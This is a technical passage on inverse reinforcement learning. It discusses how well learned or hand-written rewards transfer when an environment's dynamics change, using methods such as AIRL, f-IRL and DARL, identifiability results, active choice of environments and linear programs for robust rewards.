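*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) does without the shaping term h. It first trains a policy on an initial state reward. A classifier that takes only states as input then estimates how much more often the demonstrator visits each state than the agent does. The algorithm raises the reward along trajectories with many states the agent visits too rarely, lowers it along the others, and trains the policy again. The "f" stands for f-divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, and the paper derives the exact gradient of any such measure with respect to the reward's parameters.

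The f-IRL paper simply cites AIRL's Theorem 5.1 for its guarantee of robustness to new dynamics, so the guarantee has the same gap when outcomes are random. In the three-room example, the true reward and the swapped one lead to the same state visits, so f-IRL could return either.

Ni and colleagues gave f-IRL one demonstration for each of four simulated robots, then used the learned rewards to train new agents from scratch in the original environments. These agents reached between 82% and 102% of the demonstrator's return.

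Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, choose the reward that makes the demonstrator's actions most probable. Their algorithm, ML-IRL, alternates between one step of improving the policy and one step of improving the reward. They prove that it converges to a stationary solution at a known rate, but this doesn't ensure that the learned reward is the true one.

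Both papers repeated the disabled-ant test:

| Reward learned by | Reported by | Return on that reward | Return on the true reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only | Fu and colleagues | 130.3 | 315.5 | 41% |
| f-IRL | Ni and colleagues | 141.1 | 315.5 | 45% |
| f-IRL | Zeng and colleagues | 156.5 | 320.2 | 49% |
| ML-IRL, state-only | Zeng and colleagues | 187.7 | 320.2 | 59% |
| IQ-Learn | Zeng and colleagues | −1.0 | 320.2 | – |

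IQ-Learn derives its reward from a learned Q-function, which depends on the original dynamics, so its failure is expected given the previous section. The state-only methods all get the ant moving, but none reaches two thirds of the return possible with the true reward.

These papers don't replicate the original AIRL result. Both list exactly 130.3 for AIRL, so they appear to have copied the figure. Ni and colleagues also give −29.9 for the transferred GAIL policy, which is the original paper's score for the maze, not the ant. When they ran AIRL themselves in the ordinary environments, it reached at most 19% of the demonstrator's return despite extensive tuning. Zeng and colleagues had similar trouble and left AIRL out of their comparison of imitation methods. In the original paper, state-only AIRL reached 71% of the demonstrator's return on the healthy ant.

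### Discriminators that forget

Luo and colleagues offer one explanation for such trouble. A discriminator trains only against the current policy. By the end of training that policy is good, and the discriminator can no longer recognise a bad one. A new agent in a new environment starts out with a bad policy, so it needs guidance where the final discriminator is least reliable.

They checked this with GAIL on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, by saving the discriminator every five iterations and testing each copy on behaviour of varying quality. The early copies were better at recognising poor behaviour than the final ones, which gave it higher rewards than good behaviour. Fu and colleagues had also noticed the problem, and mixed samples from the previous 20 iterations into the discriminator's training data.

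Luo and colleagues address this by averaging the rewards from all the saved discriminators, about 100 after 500 iterations. Their method, DARL, also allows the reward to depend on actions. To keep the dynamics out of the reward, it first compresses the state and the action separately and penalises any information the compressed versions carry about the next state.

They then varied gravity between roughly half and twice its normal strength and trained new agents on the learned rewards. After each training update, they checked whether the learned and true rewards ranked the policies from before and after the update in the same order. Guessing would match the true ranking about half the time. On four robots, DARL's reward matched it in 91% to 94% of updates, and state-only AIRL's in 29% to 61%. The comparison isn't quite equal, however, because each reward was tested only on the policies that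 its own agent went through.

The penalty on information has to be moderate. Without the penalty, the half-cheetah's reward worked in the original environment but failed completely under altered gravity. When the penalty was too strong, the compressed state lost information needed for the task. This trade-off seems unavoidable, because knowing that the parcel robot is in the office is essential for rewarding it and is also a good predictor of where it will be next.

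### A rank condition from random matrix theory

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that AIRL's theory is sound and that poor results come from the reinforcement learning algorithm it uses. They replace the decomposability condition with a condition on P, the matrix of transition probabilities between states when the agent follows the optimal policy. By their Theorem 1, a learned state reward transfers to all dynamics if the discount factor is close to 1 and P − I has rank n − 1, where I is the identity matrix and n is the number of states.

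The condition is easy to satisfy, but it doesn't guarantee transfer. In the three-room example, P − I has rank 2, as required, but the swapped reward still fails after an edit. The proof averages the equation for r' − r over the policy's actions, which discards the useful requirement that the equation hold for each action separately. The proof then shows that k is constant if r' − r is zero, but the aim was to show that r' − r is constant. For any discount factor below 1, the averaged equation has a solution k for every difference between the two rewards, so it can't rule out any of those differences.

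Zhang and colleagues use random matrix theory to study how often the condition holds when P is unknown. They draw each row of P uniformly at random from all probability distributions and prove that, for a large number of states, P − I almost certainly has one singular value of zero and all the others close to 1. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states are consistent with this result. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the recovered reward is robust in large environments.

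Environments of this kind would almost always pass the correct rank test as well, so such rewards are recoverable in theory. But recovery becomes less robust as the number of states grows, because the differences between the actions' transition matrices shrink. With two actions and 2,500 states, the largest singular value of the difference is only about 0.06, so errors in the demonstrator's estimated log-odds would grow at least seventeenfold in the recovered values. Unlike in a maze, any state in such an environment can also follow any other. The paper extends the result to a few obstacles, but in its simulations the singular values move away from 1 as the barriers get wider.

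The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Zhang and colleagues compared PPO, a standard training algorithm that learns only from the current policy's data, with SAC, another standard algorithm that also reuses old data. They argue that reusing old data makes the discriminator's training unstable but helps an agent learn quickly once the reward is fixed. So they used AIRL with PPO to learn the reward in the original environment, then trained a new agent on that reward with SAC in the changed environment. In all five tests (three changes of maze, the disabled ant and an ant with legs twice as long), the new agent performed almost as well as one trained with SAC on the true reward. Using AIRL with SAC in the original environment, as Ni and colleagues had done, worked poorly.

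This suggests that much of AIRL's bad reputation comes from how others ran it. It is weaker evidence that g matches the true reward, because the algorithm as written transfers the discriminator's whole reward from step 3, which includes h and the old policy's action probabilities as well as g.

### Limits of a perfect copy

Even if AIRL recovered the original reward perfectly, it would guarantee only reward transfer. The recovered reward would be exactly as task-robust as the original, so the same changes to the dynamics would still reverse the best policy in the parcel robot's building and in the slip example.

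The other limit is that the true reward may depend on actions. Results are mixed on how much performance a state-only reward loses in practice. When Fu and colleagues tested AIRL without changing the environment, it scored 892 on the half-cheetah with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a state-action reward. Zeng and colleagues found that the state-only version of ML-IRL did better than the state-action version on the half-cheetah and slightly worse on the ant.

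If the reward can depend on actions, the original ambiguity returns. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a state-action reward generalises to new environments only if the learner recovers it up to a constant, and that recovering it up to potential shaping isn't enough.

A state-only learner has to assign the penalty for an action to some state. Suppose the fire door is heavy and the robot receives a penalty of 0.5 for pushing through it, and let the reading-room penalty be 3.8. A state reward can reproduce the door penalty with a penalty of 0.56 in the far hallway, one step later. Both original routes then have the correct returns. But after the caretaker locks the door, the robot also reaches the far hallway by the loop, where it receives the penalty without having pushed a door.

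| Reward | Hallway, before | Reading room, before and after | Loop, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, with a cost for pushing the door | 6.84 | 4.68 | 4.78 |
| State-only, with a charge in the far hallway | 6.84 | 4.68 | 4.49 |

Under the true reward the robot should take the loop, but the state-only version sends it through the reading room.

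## What one environment cannot reveal about a reward, and what others add

In the heavy-door example, the state-only learner went wrong because the true reward depended on an action. But if a learner allows for such rewards, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and collecting more demonstrations in the same building doesn't narrow them down.

A reward function is partially identifiable if several reward functions fit even unlimited data equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions remain possible given various kinds of data. They point out that whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. If all the remaining reward functions lead to the same policy, it makes no difference which one the learner returns.

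If a demonstrator takes worse actions less often, as AIRL assumes, two kinds of change to the reward do not affect the demonstrator's behaviour. These are potential shaping and next-state redistribution (S'-redistribution), which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action. Neither changes how policies rank in the training environment, so a developer who also trains the agent there can use any reward that fits the behaviour, but this no longer holds once the dynamics change.

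### Moving reward between outcomes

S'-redistribution replaces a reward r₁(s,a,s') with another reward r₂(s,a,s') that has the same expected value for every action:

Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) r₂(s,a,s') = Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) r₁(s,a,s').

In the slip example with p = 0.10, suppose a learned reward adds 45 whenever a2 ends in the trap and subtracts 5 whenever it ends in the harmless state. The expected addition is 0.1 × 45 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, so the demonstrator's behaviour gives no evidence against this reward. At p = 0.12 the expected addition is 5.4 − 4.4 = 1, which is more than the return of either action. With the signs reversed, the expected addition would be −1.

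Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. For any true reward, any two sets of dynamics, and any target number for each state-action pair, some S'-redistribution of the true reward has those targets as its expected rewards under the new dynamics, wherever the two sets of dynamics differ. The proof solves two linear equations for each state-action pair whose transition probabilities change. One preserves the expected reward under the old dynamics, and the other sets the expected reward under the new dynamics to the target. The equations always have a joint solution because two different probability distributions are linearly independent.

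Training also doesn't constrain the learned reward on transitions that never happen in training. In the parcel robot's original building, for example, nobody ever pushes at the fire door and stays put, so a learned reward could assign any number to that transition. If the caretaker locks the door and the number is above 0.7, the robot earns more by pushing forever than by going through the reading room.

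*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the result to whole policies. Even if the old and new dynamics differ in only one transition row, two rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can rank policies in almost opposite orders under the new dynamics.

These are worst cases among the rewards that fit, and an algorithm may return a different one. The troublesome reward in the slip example needs a bonus of 45 in a task where other rewards are around 1, so a learner that prefers small values would avoid it. If no added term may exceed 1 in size, the expected addition at p = 0.12 is at most 0.022, which is much less alarming but still larger than a1's lead of 0.013 there.

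### The wrap-around grid

A large number of environments isn't always necessary. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a grid in which an agent that leaves on one side reappears on the other. The agent can go up, down, left or right. On a slippery floor, "right" moves it right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability, and the other actions work similarly. On a dry floor, every action moves the agent one cell in the chosen direction.

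The reward depends on the move that actually occurs. The following two rewards have the property that the example needs:

| Move that occurs | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right, up or down | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left, up or down | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery floor, choosing "right" earns an average of (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 under A and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under B. Choosing "left" earns −1 under both, and the other two actions earn 0, so no demonstration on this floor can distinguish A from B. On the dry floor the diagonal moves never happen, so an agent trained on A always goes right and an agent trained on B always goes left.

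A preference for small numbers would select A here, which is only correct if A happens to be the true reward.

### What remains when the reward is simpler

Both the theorem and the grid depend on rewards of the form r(s,a,s'). Neither A nor B can be a state reward, because a state reward would give the same total to trips right and left around the dry grid, which pass through the same cells.

In their Appendix E, Skalse and colleagues note that S'-redistribution disappears if the reward can't depend on the next state, and that this also restricts potential shaping. But Skalse and Abate later add that with r(s,a), one can still combine S'-redistribution and potential shaping into the folded shaping term that made the parcel robot push at a locked door.

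The amount of ambiguity therefore depends on the form of the reward. The earlier count for 16 states and 4 actions, in which behaviour supplies 48 numbers, extends as follows:

| Form of reward | Numbers in the reward | Numbers left open |
|---|---|---|
| r(s,a,s') | 1,024 | 976 |
| r(s,a) | 64 | 16 |
| r(s), if the rank test succeeds | 16 | 1 (a constant) |

With r(s,a), the theorem's result for "any list of target numbers" no longer applies, because the errors for different actions all come from the same 16 potentials. These errors can still reverse the best policy. With r(s), the rank test from the previous section shows whether the reward is determined up to a constant.

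Restricting the reward to states removes most of the ambiguity by assuming that the true reward does not depend on actions. If it does, the developer needs another source of information.

### Adding a second environment

One such source is a demonstrator who pursues the same reward under different dynamics. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine r(s,a) up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains their condition in terms of shaping. Behaviour under dynamics P₁ leaves open an error of the folded form with some potential Φ, and behaviour under P₂ leaves open an error of the same form with some potential Ψ. An error can survive both sets of demonstrations only if it has both forms at once:

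γ Σ_s' P₁(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s) = γ Σ_s' P₂(s'|s,a) Ψ(s') − Ψ(s) for every s and a.

If only constant potentials satisfy this, the reward is determined up to a constant.

A building with two rooms shows how this works. The robot has two buttons, "left" and "right", which normally take it to the room on that side or keep it there. Let the reward be ρ for each step in the right-hand room plus κ for each press of "right". The true values are ρ = 1 and κ = 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Both rooms offer the same choices, so the right-hand room is worth exactly ρ more than the left-hand one. Pressing "right" instead of "left" is therefore worth

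κ + 0.9cρ,

where c is the amount by which pressing "right" raises the chance of reaching the right-hand room. Normally c is 1. If a mechanic has wired the motors the wrong way round, c is −1.

A random demonstrator with a temperature of 1 presses "right" with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(κ + 0.9cρ))). Many rewards predict the same behaviour in the normal building:

| Reward | Presses "right", normal wiring | Presses "right", swapped wiring |
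|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1, κ = 0 (true) | 71% | 29% |
| ρ = 0.5, κ = 0.45 | 71% | 50% |
| ρ = 0, κ = 0.9 | 71% | 71% |

Demonstrations in the normal building show only that κ + 0.9ρ = 0.9. A learner that settles on the last row wrongly treats a preference for a room as a preference for a button, and in the swapped building its agent would press "right" forever and stay in the left-hand room. Demonstrations in the swapped building show that κ − 0.9ρ = −0.9. Together, the two equations give the true values, κ = 0 and ρ = 1.

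Rolland and colleagues put Cao and colleagues' condition in a form that a computer can check. For two environments with n states, they build a matrix with one row per state and action and 2n columns. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1. The two wirings meet this condition, with a rank of 3. With 16 states and 4 actions, the errors that one environment cannot rule out form a 16-dimensional set in a 64-dimensional space. Two such sets chosen at random almost never share more than the constants, so two environments with unrelated dynamics will usually be enough.

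The matrix also works for two demonstrators in the same environment with different discount factors. Shaping with the wrong discount factor doesn't cancel, so an error that cancels out for one demonstrator still affects the other's behaviour.

Some errors in a reward remain no matter how many environments are used. Rolland and colleagues prove this for variables that the agent can't influence, such as the lighting in the previous section. They also give a condition under which a reward that fits two demonstrators leads to an optimal policy in a third environment, even if the demonstrations don't determine the reward.

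### How different the second environment has to be

A rank is either full or not, and a tiny change in the transition probabilities can make it full. Rolland and colleagues warn that the test can therefore mislead when the dynamics are only estimated. A developer also needs to know how well the demonstrations determine the reward.

Suppose the second building has normal wiring, but each button fails 10% of the time and sends the robot to the other room. Then c is 0.8, and the demonstrations give κ + 0.72ρ. Subtracting this from κ + 0.9ρ leaves only 0.18ρ, so an error of 0.05 in one of the measured values becomes an error of 0.28 in ρ. With the swapped wiring, subtraction leaves 1.8ρ, and the same measurement error becomes an error of 0.03 in ρ. Reaching the same accuracy with the unreliable buttons would take about a hundred times as many demonstrations.

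Each environment narrows the possible rewards to a line in the plane of ρ and κ, and the accuracy of the reward estimated from two environments depends on the angle between their lines. The lines for the normal building and the one with unreliable buttons are 6 degrees apart, while those for the normal and swapped buildings are 84 degrees apart.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) use angles of this kind for larger environments, where the rewards that demonstrations can't distinguish form a subspace with many dimensions. An environment's identifiable subspace consists of the directions in which changing the reward would change behaviour. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writing that a reward learned in one environment transfers only to dynamics whose identifiable subspace overlaps enough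 with the original one.

A second environment is most informative when a reward learned in the first would transfer to it badly. For example, the worst reward in the table (ρ = 0, κ = 0.9) predicts that the demonstrator presses "right" 71% of the time in both buildings. The correct figure is 67% in the building with unreliable buttons and 29% in the swapped building.

### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

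A developer who can choose the environments may need only a few. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an experimenter who can rearrange the maze in which a demonstrator acts. If the experimenter can choose any environment, a small number of them removes all the ambiguity that experiments can remove. If the choice is restricted, a greedy algorithm, which always picks the next environment that reveals the most, comes close to the best possible choice for a given number of environments.

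Environment design for inverse reinforcement learning, a method by Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), chooses the dynamics in which the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst. In their experiments, this produced more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than random environments did, but they did not prove any guarantee.

Villin and colleagues provide one for a finite set of environments. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator is random in the way described above, with a known temperature. Their method has two phases:

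1. In the warm-up, the learner asks for demonstrations in each environment in turn, until it has a reasonable estimate of the reward.
2. In the active phase, it calculates the information gain of every environment, asks for a demonstration in the one with the largest gain, updates its estimate and repeats.

The estimate is the reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is closest to optimal. The information in an environment measures how much the optimal behaviour there would change if each part of the reward changed slightly. Potential shaping, for example, does not change it at all. The information gain compares this with the information the learner has already collected, and is large if the environment is informative about a part of the reward on which the learner has little data. The warm-up is necessary in theory because the calculation depends on the unknown reward and is unreliable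 until the estimate is roughly right.

Suppose the available set contains nine two-room buildings with normal wiring and one with swapped wiring. After one demonstration in each, the information gain is 1/9 for another demonstration with normal wiring and 1 for another with swapped wiring. The learner therefore chooses the swapped building for the next eight rounds, until it has nine demonstrations of each kind. A learner that kept cycling through all ten buildings would get 90% of its demonstrations from those with normal wiring, repeating what it had already learned.

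The paper proves that the largest loss of return in any available environment then shrinks at a rate of about 1/n over n rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The loss shrinks faster than the typical error in the reward, which falls at about 1/√n, because the loss grows with the square of the error for a demonstrator of this kind. The number of available environments affects the length of the warm-up but not the 1/n rate. The number of reward dimensions they can reveal between them matters instead.

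For an environment outside the set, the bound has a second term that doesn't shrink with more demonstrations. It comes from the parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but can't be learned from any of the available ones. If all ten buildings had normal wiring, no number of demonstrations from them would show whether the robot should press "right" in a building with swapped wiring, so the set would have to be more varied.

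### What active selection gained

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner had a set of ten environments and saw 100 demonstrations. The table shows 100 times the largest loss of return across 1,000 new environments. All ten environments differed strongly from one another in the "evenly varied" sets, while some were similar in the "unevenly varied" sets.

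| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Active, without warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active, with warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Most of the improvement in the evenly varied sets comes from using several environments, and taking turns among them works almost as well as active selection. Active selection helps more in the unevenly varied sets, where it reduces the loss by about a third compared with taking turns. In the last two rows, a reward learned by inverse reinforcement learning in a single environment transferred worse than a plain copy of the demonstrator's policy.

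The active learner saved the most demonstrations on a set of 100 small mazes with three goals of different value. Without the warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that taking turns reached with 100. With the warm-up, it needed about 60. The version without the warm-up has no guarantee but works best in practice, so the warm-up that the theory requires is evidently too cautious.

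The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator that can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the reward is the same in all the cells it can reach. A developer picking mazes by hand would probably have left these mazes out.

Active selection also takes less computation than environment design. With 100 mazes, by round 50, environment design must solve on the order of 5,000 reinforcement learning problems to choose the next maze, whereas the active learner reuses policies it has already computed. But all these tests used small environments with known dynamics and an ideal demonstrator. The guarantee also covers suboptimal demonstrators, with an additional error proportional to how far they fall short of optimal behaviour.

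### Teaching with more than demonstrations

In active learning, the learner chooses the environments without knowing the reward, so a teacher who knows it can choose better. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons of two trajectories, corrections of a trajectory and emergency stops.

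They translate all four into statements that one trajectory is at least as good as another. For instance, an emergency stop counts as a preference for staying in the current state over carrying on. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, each statement rules out half of the possible weights. The volume of the remaining weights measures the ambiguity.

With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest volume of possible reward functions, because a single demonstration implies that the chosen route is better than every alternative. With unlimited feedback of one kind, comparisons left the least ambiguity about the reward, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

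For the parcel robot, comparing two routes can reveal more about the reward than demonstrating the best route in the original building. The demonstration shows only that the reading-room penalty is above 0.9, and repeating it adds nothing. If a person also says that the loop past the loading bay is better than the route through the reading room, although neither is the best route, the lower limit on the penalty rises to about 3.7. A demonstration of the loop after the caretaker has locked the fire door provides the same information, so a comparison can sometimes replace a second environment.

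Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result under the usual model of preferences between short segments, in which choice probabilities depend on summed reward. Unlimited comparisons then determine r(s,a,s') for every transition possible in the environment, so S'-redistribution can only affect impossible transitions. But Knox and colleagues found that this model describes people's choices poorly. Comparisons also can't cover a transition that only an edit to the environment makes possible, such as pushing at a locked door.

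The teaching algorithm of Larian and colleagues first picks the environments that together rule out the most rewards, again greedily, and then picks feedback within them that takes little effort to give. With the same budget, rewards taught this way led to substantially smaller losses in new environments than rewards taught with uniformly chosen feedback. The main obstacle is that the teacher needs to know the reward as a list of weights, and a designer who had such a list could give it directly to the agent. The method is more relevant as a guide to which situations to ask people about when they can recognise good behaviour but can't write down a reward.

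### When the learner is wrong about the dynamics

To infer a reward from demonstrations, a learner needs to know what the demonstrator's actions could bring about. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano et al., 2021) studies what happens when the learner's model of the dynamics is wrong, and proposes an algorithm that reduces the harm. Skalse and Abate show why no method can remove the harm entirely for rewards of the form r(s,a,s'). If the assumed dynamics differ even slightly from the real ones, the learner may infer a reward that is very far from the true one. In the floor example, a learner that watches a demonstrator on the slippery floor but believes the floor is dry could mistake reward B for reward A.

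State rewards are usually less sensitive to errors about the dynamics. Suppose a learner knows that κ is 0 in the two-room building and believes that the buttons always work, when they fail 10% of the time. It infers ρ = 0.8 instead of 1, and its agent still goes to the right-hand room. The inference becomes dangerous only if the buttons have almost no effect. If they work 51% of the time and the learner believes 49%, it infers ρ = −1.

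Adding a second environment can make the inferred reward worse if it is too similar to the first. Suppose κ is unknown again, and the learner sees demonstrations in the normal building and in the one with unreliable buttons. It believes the second building's buttons fail 10% of the time, but they fail 15% of the time. It then infers ρ = 1.5 and κ = −0.45, which is a penalty for pressing "right" that doesn't exist. In a building where the buttons work 60% of the time, an agent with this reward presses "left", although "right" is better. If the second building has swapped wiring instead, and the learner overlooks a 5% failure rate there, the error in the dynamics is the same size, but the learner infers ρ = 0.95 and κ = 0.045.

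## Choosing reward values that work in many environments

A designer who writes a reward by hand knows the desired behaviour and needs reward values that make it optimal, preferably in every environment the agent may meet. How far this is possible depends on whether the designer can list those environments in advance.

### One linear program for several environments

Suppose the designer knows the dynamics P_i of each environment and the policy π_i that the agent should follow there. The policies may differ. The parcel robot, for example, should take the hallway in the original building and the loop once the caretaker has locked the fire door. The inequalities that Batra uses to compare dynamics also tell the designer which state rewards make each policy optimal. With a factor of γ and a margin m added, they read

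γ · [P_i(s,π_i(s)) − P_i(s,a)] · (I − γP_i^π)⁻¹ r ≥ m

for every environment i, every state s and every action a other than the intended one. The left-hand side is the amount by which a falls short of the intended action, so m is the smallest action gap in any of the environments.

The dynamics and policies are fixed, so every inequality is linear in r and m. The designer can therefore combine the inequalities from all the environments into one linear program and solve it for the reward with the largest margin. The rewards need limits, such as −1 and 1, because doubling every reward doubles the margin. If the largest margin is zero, no state reward makes all the intended actions strictly best. The designer should leave out comparisons between equally good actions, such as the two directions out of the farthest cell of the parcel robot's loop, because these force the margin to zero.

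Abel and colleagues prove that a program of this kind finds a suitable reward, or shows that none exists, in polynomial time. They first do this for one environment and then combine the constraints of several. Their version compares returns from the starting state and allows more than one acceptable policy. It compares the acceptable policies only with the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because one can turn any policy into an optimal one through a series of improvements, each in a single state, and a series that starts outside the acceptable set has to pass through the fringe to get in. With 16 states, 4 actions and one acceptable policy, the fringe contains 48 of the more than four billion policies.

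The main drawback is that the designer must first work out the right behaviour in each environment. Abel and colleagues used their program on a small grid where 35% of moves slip sideways. The acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to a fire, the agent moved in a safe direction and relied on slipping to make progress. A standard learning algorithm soon found one of these policies with the designed reward. Without slipping, an agent following the same policy might never get past the fire, so the designer would have to specify a different policy.

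A reward that works in the listed environments may also work in others. If two environments differ in only one transition row, and a policy is optimal in both under the same reward, it is also optimal in every mixture of the two. This is because the policy's value function moves along a straight line as the row changes from one version to the other, so an advantage that isn't positive at either end can't be positive in between.

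This can fail if two rows change. Suppose a lift takes the robot to floor A in one environment and to floor B in another. The door on floor B leads to the office in both environments, but the door on floor A leads there only in the first and to a locked cellar in the second. Taking the lift therefore always gets the robot to the office in either environment. In the mixture halfway between them, a quarter of the lift trips end in the cellar, so the stairs may be the better choice.

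### Tasks that no reward can express

The program can fail even for a single environment. The simplest example from Abel and colleagues has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use each action in exactly one state. If both policies are optimal, both actions must be optimal in both states, so a policy that always takes the first action is also optimal, even though the designer wanted to exclude it. This happens under any dynamics and any discount factor.

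"Always move in the same direction" is a similar task on a grid, and it permits four policies, one for each direction. If all four are optimal from every cell, then every direction is optimal in every cell, so zigzagging is optimal too, even though the task forbids it. The agent would have to remember which direction it started in, and a reward that depends only on the present state and action can't depend on that direction.

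Sometimes a reward can put every acceptable policy ahead of the unacceptable ones even when it can't make the acceptable policies equal in value. Suppose the designer of the two-state task accepts every policy except the one that always takes the second action. No reward can make the other three equal without making the fourth equal as well, but a reward that favours the first action in both states puts all three ahead of the fourth.

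To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, some of the 200 sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

### When each environment has a reward but the pair has none

A task can also be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward function works in both. Abel and colleagues prove this for state-based rewards using an example with two states, s₁ and s₂. The task is to take action a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. In the first environment, a₁ keeps the agent in its current state and a₂ moves it to the other, so the desired policy takes the agent to s₁ and keeps it there. In the second environment, the actions' effects are swapped, so the same policy takes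 the agent to s₂ and keeps it there. The reward must therefore be higher in s₁ for the first environment but higher in s₂ for the second.

They conclude that Alice, the designer in their thought experiment, must know exactly which environment Bob will inhabit. But in this example Alice wants the same button presses whatever the buttons do. If she wanted the agent to be in s₁, a reward of 1 there would work in both environments. If she cared about which buttons the agent pressed, a reward of the form r(s,a) would work. The slip example is a harder problem, because there the designer wants the same outcome, a clean arrival at the goal, in every environment.

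### The slip example as a linear program

In the slip example, the designer wants the agent to take a2 whatever the slip probability p. With a reward of 1 at the goal and −r in both bad states, each value of p gives one inequality that r must satisfy. The table shows how the discounted visits change when the agent takes a2 instead of a1, and the resulting constraint on r.

| Slip probability p | Change in goal visits | Change in bad visits | a2 is best if |
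|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.064 | −0.40 | r > 0.16 |
| 0.12 | −0.077 | −0.32 | r > 0.24 |
| 0.30 | −0.192 | +0.40 | r < −0.48 |

Any penalty above 0.24 therefore works for both p = 0.10 and p = 0.12. A penalty of 0.25 is enough, but the margin is only 0.003, and the best action switches once p passes 0.122. If penalties can go up to 1, the program sets the penalty to 1. The margin is then 0.24, and the best action doesn't switch until p = 0.172. So maximising the margin also helps in environments that the designer didn't list.

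No single penalty works for both p = 0.10 and p = 0.30, which lie on either side of the limit of 0.2. Littman and colleagues say their example may be a bit contrived, but they report the same phenomenon in large and natural state spaces.

If the solver may also choose the goal's reward, it finds a solution that penalises the goal. With −1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, a2 is best for every p above zero because it reaches the goal less often. This reward satisfies the program, which only checks which action is best, but it would fail in any environment where the agent could stand still. The designer should therefore either require a positive reward at the goal or add such an environment to the list.

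### Separate prices for the two bad states

The designer could instead give the two bad states different penalties. Let c₁ be the penalty in the state that a1 passes through and c₂ the penalty in the trap. Then a2 is best when

0.8c₁ − 4p·c₂ > 0.64p.

The earlier choice of c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0 satisfies this for every p below 1, but it relies on knowing which bad state is the trap. Suppose someone rearranges the furniture so that the two states swap roles. At p = 0.10, a1 passes through the unpenalised state and earns 0.64, while a2 risks getting stuck in the penalised one and earns 0.18, so the agent takes a1 and touches a bad state every time. A single penalty for both states would be unaffected by the swap.

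If the list contains both arrangements, separate penalties have no advantage. The condition for the swapped arrangement is the one above with c₁ and c₂ exchanged. Adding the two conditions and dividing by two gives

(0.8 − 4p) · (c₁ + c₂)/2 > 0.64p,

which is the condition for a single penalty equal to the average of c₁ and c₂. So if any pair of penalties works for both arrangements, their average works too, and p = 0.10 and p = 0.30 are again incompatible.

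### How heavy a penalty has to be

Designers often respond to such problems by making the penalty very large. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that this works in deterministic systems where failure is final and there is a limit on how long failure can take once it has become unavoidable. Every penalty above some finite threshold makes the agent avoid failure wherever possible, without otherwise changing what is optimal. Larger penalties do no harm because the agent can avoid them altogether. In the slip example the agent can't avoid them, since even a2 leads to a bad state with probability p.

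The threshold still depends on the dynamics. Some states make failure inevitable before it happens, such as driving towards a wall too fast to stop. If the crash comes 20 steps later and the discount factor is 0.9, the penalty is discounted to 12% of its nominal size at the point when the agent could still have braked. A change to the dynamics that delays the crash can therefore make an adequate penalty too small.

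Massiani and colleagues also show that penalties are ill-suited to tasks with a permitted level of risk. In their example, one action is safe and the other earns a reward but causes a failure. The agent always takes the risky action if the penalty is below a certain threshold, and never takes it if the penalty is above that threshold. At the threshold, the two actions tie, so the reward doesn't determine how often the agent takes the risk.

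Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, treat random environments in which unsafe states end the episode and there is no discounting. They prove that a penalty larger than

(R_max − R_min) · D/C

always makes the optimal policy one that minimises the chance of ending in an unsafe state. R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish. C, the controllability, is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of finishing safely, measured in the state where it matters most. In their four-state example, C is |1 − 2p|, where p controls the randomness of the moves. It falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0.1 at p = 0.45, which alone makes the required penalty ten times as large.

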